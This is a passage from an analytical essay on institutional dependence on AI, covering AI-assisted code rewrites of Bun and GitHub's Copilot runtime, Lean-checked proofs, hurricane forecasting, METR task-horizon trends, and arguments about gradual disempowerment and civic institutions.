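A software fix protects only the people who install it. Publishing one can make everyone else less safe for a while, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. One flaw Mythos found was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. It would have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. The maintainers have fixed the library, but the fix doesn't protect devices whose manufacturers no longer send updates. The number of flaws fixed at the source therefore overstates how well users are protected.

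### Rewriting Bun

A rewritten program keeps running without the AI that wrote it, but someone has to maintain it. Bun, a tool for building and running JavaScript software, has more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, who works at Anthropic, used a pre-release version of Fable 5 to translate its roughly 535,000 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) reports that the work cost about $165,000 and took 11 days, compared with an estimated year for three engineers.

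As many as 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others, which saw only the finished change, looked for mistakes. Bun's existing tests then made more than a million checks of the program's behavior. The tests were written in a third language, so they worked on both versions.

The rewrite still introduced 19 bugs that Sumner knows of, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary command was inside an error check. Zig always ran the command, but Rust leaves that kind of check out of the version users receive, and the command was left out with it.

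One benefit of rewriting Bun from Zig to Rust does not depend on AI. Rust's compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run, rejects many of the memory errors that used to make Bun crash. It also makes the program clean up memory automatically, which programmers had to remember to do themselves in Zig. After building the same test project 2,000 times, the old version was using 6,745 megabytes of memory and the new one 609. The compiler will apply these rules to every future change, whoever writes it, although programmers have switched off some of the protections in sections that make up about 4% of the Rust code.

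The US order of June 2026 provided a partial test of what lasts after a model is withdrawn. On 17 June, five days after Anthropic turned off Fable, the company's programming tool, Claude Code, switched to the Rust version of Bun, which Fable had written. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes a meeting between Gergely and Sumner while Fable was still unavailable. The program worked without Fable, but other Claude models remained available, so the episode does not show whether the staff could maintain Bun without AI.

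Sumner gives good reasons to think they could. The translation follows the old code so closely that anyone who understands one version should understand the other. He also read much of the translation side by side with the original, and he wrote the first version of Bun in a year without AI.

The way the team has worked since then gives reason for doubt. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen counts 15,800 changes in one month from an automated account called "robobun" and 790 from Sumner. More than 5,000 proposed changes were waiting for a decision. Piirainen also quotes Sumner as writing that most proposals now come from "Claude prompting Claude". Counting changes is a poor way to measure who understands a program, since one human decision can matter more than a hundred small corrections. But if the team lost AI, it would have to maintain a lot of recent code that people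 had not written and might not have read closely.

Bun is also growing. In August, *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced more than 2,900 fixes and new tools for handling images, controlling web browsers and scheduling tasks. In October, *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) added a tool for checking TypeScript code and fixed another 166 issues. AI makes such features easy to add, but each one increases the work of maintaining Bun, and the staff know these features less well than the code they translated from Zig.

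Sumner does not report that the team tried maintaining the program without AI. The team could test this by planting faults in old and new parts of the program and timing engineers as they repaired them without AI. If repairs to the new parts took much longer, the team would know which code to study while it still had AI to explain it.

### Rewriting GitHub's Copilot agent

GitHub moved the software that runs its Copilot programming agent to Rust more gradually. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the project took about three and a half months and produced more than 800,000 lines. Stephen Toub, the engineer who led it, spent about three weeks of his own time and $120,000 on AI. He estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. According to the summary of Toub's *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), such a large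 rewrite was unaffordable before AI agents.

The engineers replaced one component at a time and released 135 versions as they went. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 sets of changes, which went through automated tests and human review. This gave the team more chances to learn the new code than a single switch would have. But according to Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, no human read all 800,000 lines. At 300 lines an hour, reading them all would take one person about 2,700 hours, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work, and could easily have doubled the cost of the project.

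Before AI, many teams maintained programs without having read every line, but they usually relied on colleagues who had written the parts they hadn't read. When AI has written most of a program, there may be no such colleague, so the team needs good tests and written explanations instead.

The old program is also valuable as a record of what the new one should do. Engineer's Codex warns that AI agents tend to miss an old system's hidden behaviour. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes this problem in the company's rewrite of the system through which customers' software reaches Claude. Claude wrote a first version of the central part in about a week, but the company then had to find a way to verify it, because customers often rely on quirks that no test covers. Anthropic checked the new system against the existing one, and teams of Claude agents tracked down the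 differences. An institution that deletes its old system as soon as the replacement works loses a fallback and this way of checking later repairs.

### Proofs checked in Lean

A mathematical proof can last longer than almost anything else AI produces. In the programming language Lean, people or AI systems can write a theorem and its proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the previous ones and from accepted axioms. The kernel applies the same check whoever wrote the proof, so people can rely on the result without trusting the AI that found it. Anyone can repeat the check on their own computer after the AI is withdrawn.

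People still have to confirm that the theorem in Lean means what they think it means. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean's counting numbers, because they do not go below zero. A careless translation could turn a hard theorem into an easy or irrelevant one, and the kernel would accept a correct proof of it. Readers also need to check that the author has not added a convenient assumption, and Lean can list the assumptions on request. For many theorems, reading the statement and its definitions is far less work than following a proof thousands of lines long.

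A Lean proof stays valid, but its file can stop working because Lean and its main library of mathematics change often, and a proof written for one version may fail in the next. Saving the original versions of Lean and the library alongside the proof solves most of this problem. Updating the proof takes someone who knows Lean, though not necessarily someone who could have discovered the theorem.

Mathematicians can use the result of a checked proof immediately, but they have to study the argument to learn a method that makes them better at proving other theorems. The Chinese steel plants that received Soviet furnaces without training were in a similar position.

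The same technique can protect software. Engineers can prove that a program meets an exact specification, which rules out whole classes of flaws instead of removing them one at a time. Attackers can still exploit anything the specification leaves out, such as a fault in the hardware or an employee who gives away a password. Within those limits, the protection does not weaken when attackers get better tools. It lasts until someone changes the program. The engineers then need a new proof, and they may need AI again if AI wrote the first one.

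### Hurricane forecasts

A hurricane forecast can't protect anyone once the storm has passed, so AI forecasting is almost purely a service. The US National Hurricane Center, which began using a Google DeepMind model in the 2025 season, issues a new forecast every six hours during a storm. If the center lost the model, it would have to produce the next forecast without it.

Without AI, the centre's forecasts would get worse but would not stop, so AI is, in Shelby's terms, a degradable part of the service. American and European weather services still run models that calculate the movement of air, heat and moisture from the laws of physics, including one designed for hurricanes. Aircraft fly into storms to take measurements, and human specialists compare the models and write the official forecast. The centre also keeps simple statistical models, which predict a storm's path from its current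 motion and the behaviour of past storms, mainly as a baseline for judging better models.

AI forecasting still depends on older forecasting systems. Most AI weather models learned from decades of weather records reconstructed with the help of physics-based models. They also usually start each forecast from an estimate of the current atmosphere that a conventional system has assembled from satellite, balloon and aircraft data. This gives weather services a practical reason to keep the conventional system running. That could change, because researchers are developing AI models that work directly from observations. A government looking for savings might then question paying for supercomputers and physicists to produce less accurate forecasts.

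The centre can check AI forecasts better than most institutions can check the AI they use, because within days it can compare each forecast with what the storm did. It cannot retrain Google's model itself, but it could switch to another. In December 2025 the US weather agency started running its own AI system, adapted from an earlier Google model. A replacement might be less accurate, especially at first.

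The usual accuracy figures compare the official forecast with each model. They do not show how well today's forecasters would do without AI, because the forecasters have already seen its predictions. To find out at little risk, the centre could ask one specialist to write a second, unpublished forecast for each storm without looking at any AI model. If those forecasts were less accurate than the official ones from before 2025, forecasters' skills could be starting to fade, though the storms could also have been harder to predict.

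### Using AI to build resilience

Several writers have proposed using AI to make societies harder to harm. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued for speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack, such as cleaner indoor air and more secure software. In 2024 Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argued that limits on who can use dangerous AI will become harder to maintain as the technology gets cheaper, so societies also need to adapt by avoiding, defending against and recovering from harmful uses.

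The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* argues for giving advanced AI to open-source maintainers, who face growing numbers of attacks and bug reports, many of them AI-generated. Anthropic expects AI to let developers catch flaws before release, and hopes this will eventually make important code much harder to attack. It also recommends older measures that do not depend on fixing any single flaw, such as safer default settings and requiring more than a password to log in.

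These proposals include both lasting improvements and services that need AI to keep running. Better ventilation, safer settings and code in a language that prevents memory errors would go on protecting people without AI, but AI checks on every new version of a program would stop. A government that fears losing access might therefore accept less protection now in return for protection that lasts. Suppose it can spend the same money on monitoring that provides 30 units of protection while the AI is running, or on rebuilding a system to provide 20 units that fade by 2% a month. Monitoring is better if access continues, but a year after a cutoff it would provide nothing, while the rebuilt system would still provide almost 16 units.

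The main objection is that defences built with AI may also need AI to maintain them. Suppose an institution's protection fades by 5% a month and its staff can add 5 units a month unaided, which is enough to keep it at 100 units. If attackers start using AI and the loss rises to 20% a month, the same work will maintain only 25 units, so the institution needs AI to stay at 100. Refusing to use AI would not have avoided this, since the attackers would have improved anyway. Bun, a JavaScript runtime, already relies partly on AI for maintenance. An automated tester feeds it unusual inputs around the clock and sends any faults to Claude, which drafts repairs for people to review.

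The objection is strong for network defence but weak for flood walls. Even in network defence, an institution can reduce d by removing unneeded features, disconnecting equipment that doesn't need to be online, and proving the most important parts correct. It can also depend on AI without depending on one supplier. In this example, a downloaded open-weight model that adds 15 units a month would fill the gap, because the staff and the model together would supply the 20 units needed to stay at 100.

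Institutions with few engineers have fewer of these options. They benefit from repairs to widely used open-source code without needing AI themselves, if someone installs the updates. But they may have to buy the rest of their protection as a complete service from a foreign company. If that service ended, they would keep the repaired code but have nobody to maintain it.

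## When the partner improves faster than the learner

Countries that caught up were usually behind people who did the same work somewhat better. In 1973 Japanese manufacturers were about 2.6 times as productive as Korean ones. If Korean firms had then improved by 8% a year and Japanese firms by 3%, the Korean firms would have caught up in about 20 years. Japan could not have spared enough engineers to run Korea's factories, and Korean engineers could understand what the Japanese taught them.

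An institution that uses AI may not be able to count on any of this. The frontier is moving much faster, AI may become able to do all the staff's work, and people may be unable to understand some of what it discovers.

### How fast the frontier is moving

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete, using a method explained in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR records how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then gives models the same tasks and fits a curve to show how their success rate falls as the tasks get longer for people. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. It measures how hard a task the model can manage, and the model usually finishes much faster than a person would.

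Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase in a year. METR (2026) had found a doubling time of around seven months in the original data from 2019 to 2025, or slightly more than a tripling each year.

Estimates of how fast AI task lengths are growing seem more reliable than estimates of the lengths themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every estimated task length 2.3 times too long or too short. Handling tasks ten times longer also doesn't necessarily mean a model is ten times more capable. *On the estimation and validity of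 AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

AI looks less capable in everyday work, where instructions are vaguer and success is harder to check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) extrapolates METR's chart to 1 September and estimates an 80% success rate on tasks lasting 26.7 hours. Records of work inside OpenAI and Google imply the same success rate only on tasks lasting about 12 minutes and 9 minutes, respectively. Some of these tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would lower these figures. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Both results can be true, because an agent can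 complete nearly half of its three-hour tasks and still fail at more than a fifth of its 15-minute ones.

The pace could also change. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says a separate METR study found that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. Outsiders can't check this properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

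### Growing capacity and growing need

Task length does not measure need. METR points out that a thousand separate one-hour problems do not make a thousand-hour task. The security agency in the earlier examples has a queue of separate cases, so its need is measured in cases per week. If each case takes two hours, a model that can manage 200-hour tasks may be no better at clearing the queue than one that can manage 20-hour tasks.

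The agency's need grows as frontier models improve only if someone uses them in ways that create more work for the agency. Attackers may do this, and a court may receive more and longer claims once litigants can draft them with AI. A flood authority's need hardly changes, because better models don't make floods more frequent or severe.

Suppose the agency can clear 25 cases a week without AI and needs to clear 50. Its staff learn well, and its capacity alone grows by 20% a year, an assumed figure that would be very good for most institutions. If the need grows at a yearly rate g, the share it covers alone after t years is

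50% × (1.2/(1 + g))^t.

| Growth in need | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 72% | 104% |
| 10% a year | 55% | 60% | 71% |
| 20% a year | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Doubles every year | 30% | 18% | 6% |
| Tenfold every year | 6% | 0.7% | 0.01% |

If the need stays fixed, the agency can manage without AI in the fourth year. If the need grows by 10% a year, this takes about eight years. If it doubles every year, the agency's staff still become twice as productive in four years, but the share of the need they can cover without AI shrinks to almost nothing.

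The last row, in which need keeps pace with task length, is an extreme case that nobody has observed. But the agency's cover would shrink even if the link were far weaker. At METR's current pace, task length doubles 3.3 times a year, so the agency falls behind if each doubling adds more than about 5.6% to its need. At the older seven-month pace, the limit would have been about 11%. An agency could start to find out whether the true figure is above or below these limits by tracking its caseload as new models come out.

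When frontier models improve quickly, the agency's fallbacks also become outdated quickly. If the agency keeps a downloaded model in reserve, that model's horizon will be about a third of that of the best current models after six months and a tenth after a year. The old model will still be good enough for the routine cases it already handles, but the gap matters a great deal if attackers have the newer model.

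### A partner that can do all the work

Foreign experts used to be scarce and expensive, which gave whoever paid them a reason to train local staff. The adviser in the earlier example needed two days to write a ministry's monthly supply plan, or 30 days to teach a local officer to write it. If the adviser costs $1,000 a day, each plan costs $2,000 and the teaching costs $30,000. An officer on $100 a day can then write the plan in two days for $200, so the teaching pays for itself in about 17 months.

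Now suppose an AI system can write the plan for $20. The officer costs ten times as much, so teaching the officer never pays for itself, even if an AI tutor does it for free. The ministry would have to treat the extra $180 a month as insurance against losing the AI, and a finance minister looking for savings may see it as waste.

Training may decline before AI can do the job. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this "anticipatory disinvestment" in *Gradual Disempowerment*. People who expect AI to take over a kind of work have less reason to learn it, and employers have less reason to teach it. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes employers more likely to turn to AI.

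AI cannot yet take over a whole institution. Newsroom America reports that in METR's newer tests, models had to design evaluations of AI for METR's researchers, who judged none of the evaluations useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People at the company still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a model. But OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so an institution that plans to keep its staff because AI lacks judgement may be relying on a short-lived advantage.

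In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue that even artificial general intelligence would not bring a "truly post-human bureaucracy". A welfare office, for example, has to settle disputes between people who want different things, and a more capable system would not remove those differences. But an office could keep people for those decisions and leave everything else to AI, and its staff would then be unable to run the office without it.

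### Knowledge that people may be unable to absorb

A Soviet engineer could explain why a furnace had to reach a certain temperature, and a Chinese engineer with enough chemistry could understand the answer. With AI, either step may fail. Developers often can't say why their model gave a particular answer, because its know-how is spread over billions of parameters that nobody can read like a manual. And even a good explanation might be too long or too difficult for anyone to follow.

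Board games offer some evidence about what people can learn from a partner they will never match. AI overtook the best human Go players in 2016. Minkyu Shin and colleagues later examined 5.8 million moves by professionals and found that the players' decisions had improved significantly since then. In a small chess experiment, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted strategic ideas from the program AlphaZero, and four grandmasters solved more of the related positions after studying examples. The players' unaided ability rose even though the machines remained far stronger. Games have clear rules and a definite winner, though, so ideas about running a hospital may be harder to extract and test.

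At present, the amount of work AI produces is probably a bigger obstacle to understanding it than its difficulty. A competent programmer could understand any page of GitHub's rewritten Copilot software, but reading all of it would take more than a year. An institution can reduce this problem by asking for shorter programs, dividing them into parts that people can study separately, and having AI explain the parts that matter most. It can do much less when people still can't understand a result after the best available explanation.

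Kulveit and colleagues think such cases could become common. They suggest that financial markets might move too quickly for people to take part, and an economy run by AI might become too complex for anyone to regulate. This is a forecast, but an institution can look for early signs of it by asking staff to study something an AI has made and then repair or change it. If staff can't do this however long they study, training will not make them independent of AI for that task. The institution would need a simpler method that its staff understand, even if it works less well.

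### How an institution can grow stronger while its people lose their hold on it

So far, the question has been whether an institution, as the weaker party, could manage without its partner. Kulveit and colleagues consider people's control over institutions. They argue that the economy, culture and the state could all drift away from what people want as AI takes over the work, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

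Their argument starts from the claim that these systems serve people fairly well today, but not automatically. People influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also simply because the systems need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxes, soldiers, officials and a population that mostly obeys the law without force. Kulveit and colleagues think this need helps to explain why governments set up public schools and extended political rights, and they cite South Korea and Taiwan, where investment in education helped lead to democracy.

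AI weakens the need for people by offering a replacement. Companies that keep people in charge may lose to competitors that don't, and governments face similar pressure. Once a government can raise money and enforce its decisions with few people, it has less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated or content. AI may also act on existing bad incentives, such as the profit from selling addictive products, more effectively than people did.

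In Emerson's terms, the people are the supplier, and AI gives the government an alternative to them. Suppose a government raises 100 a year, of which 80 comes from taxes on people's work and spending. If half of them refused to pay, it would lose 40% of its budget. Now suppose AI makes the country richer, so that the government raises 200, but only 20 comes from people and the rest from AI companies. If half the people refused to pay, the government would lose only 5% of its budget. It could afford to treat its citizens much better, but they would have far less power to make it do so.

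The losses may reinforce one another. Voters might try to protect people's jobs through the law, but companies that profit from AI can spend part of their growing wealth on influencing both the law and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in which people stay prosperous but no longer steer the economy, from a worse one, in which people can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. They fear that either outcome could become permanent, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent that.

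Owning the technology would not solve this problem. A state with its own chips, models and engineers could be independent of foreign suppliers and still need its citizens less each year. It might even become harder to control, because foreign suppliers could no longer withhold technology in protest at how it treated its citizens.

### Doubts about the argument

Kulveit and colleagues may overestimate how firmly institutions were tied to the public to begin with. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion with policy on 1,779 issues in the United States and concluded in 2014 that average citizens had little independent influence on what the government did. Later researchers who used the same data found that rich and middle-class Americans agreed on about nine issues in ten, so ordinary people often got what they wanted anyway. If they got it mainly because richer people wanted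 it too, AI would have less popular control to destroy, but the public would also be less able to notice the change and resist it.

We also don't know how much governments neglect people whose money they don't need. Foreign aid should have a similar effect to taxes on AI companies, since both free a government from relying on taxes from ordinary citizens, but studies of aid in Africa have produced conflicting results on whether it harms the quality of government. Many oil-rich states are undemocratic, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions may survive a large fall in the state's need for those taxes. However, advanced AI might also replace teachers, soldiers and officials, which oil did not do in Norway.

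In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) regard AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. AI may find new drugs sooner, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

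If they are right, the need in the table may grow much more slowly than task length, and institutions will have time to adapt. The argument works better for medicine than for computer security, where attackers need no licence, clinical trial or committee approval. Slow organisations may also adopt AI faster than they learn to manage without it. A power company, for example, can install a new system in months but take years to train enough people to work without it. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that AI is rapidly becoming integral to America's critical infrastructure, and that its adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks.

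Kapoor and colleagues do not think slow change makes society safe by default. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks and want it to be central, alongside serious reform of existing institutions. They criticise people who treat today's professions and procedures as fixed. Keeping people in every job that AI could do would preserve some unaided skill, but it could deny the public better services, such as self-driving cars that crash less often than human drivers.

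### Civic institutions

Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, make a more immediate argument about the rule of law, universities and the free press. They think these institutions last because the people in them cooperate, explain and answer for their decisions, and adapt when circumstances change. AI systems, they say, wear away expertise, cut short decision-making and isolate people from one another. Stanford CIS's *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* stresses that Hartzog and Silbey expect this damage from AI that works as intended and do not mainly blame misuse. They conclude that AI puts democratic institutions "on death row" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

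An institution in this sense is more than an organisation, a distinction that Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog (2026) discuss in *Scaling Laws*. A court is an organisation with judges, clerks and a building. The rule of law is an institution, a wider set of rules and expectations, including that a judge will listen to both sides and give reasons. A court could use AI to decide three times as many cases and still weaken the rule of law if losers no longer believed that anyone had considered their arguments.

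This shows a weakness in measuring an institution by how many cases it clears. A security agency benefits from a repaired flaw no matter who found it, but part of what the public needs from a court is for a person to decide and take responsibility. The number of cases a court clears with AI therefore overstates what it achieves, and a test of how many cases the judges could decide unaided would not measure the loss of trust.

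The argument is weaker as a prediction about all uses of AI. A clerk who uses AI to find a misfiled document doesn't affect the judge's reasoning, and a translation tool may let someone follow a trial they otherwise couldn't. Hartzog and Silbey's argument would therefore have to distinguish tasks that are central to the institution's purpose from those that support it. The distinction won't always be obvious. If a judge reads only an AI summary of the evidence, a task that looks like support determines which facts the judge considers.

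### Which historical lessons still hold

Training may still be worth more than equipment, but its effects may need to appear sooner. The Soviet-trained steel plants took decades to reach their full advantage, and much of it came from a general ability to do research and adopt new methods. Teaching staff to use this year's model is more like supplying equipment than training them. Learning to define a problem, check an answer and replace a supplier should stay useful for longer, though AI may improve at these tasks too.

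Rising fees were one sign to Korean firms that they should switch to their own research. Price will probably be a worse guide for AI customers. A customer that falls further behind doesn't threaten its supplier, so its fees may never rise. Low prices could encourage it to keep renting long after it should have built a fallback.

Import substitution faces the same difficulty more severely. A country that protects its AI developers until they match the frontier may wait forever, as Brazil might have with its computer makers. Protection makes more sense when the goal is fixed, such as a model good enough to run emergency dispatch at today's standard. Such a model can become cheaper to build every year, even as the frontier advances.

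Withdrawal tests remain useful, but their results go out of date faster. Suppose a test shows that the security agency's staff could cover 120% of the need without AI. If their capacity grows by 20% a year while the need doubles each year, they will fall short after about four months, and an annual test would reveal the shortfall too late.
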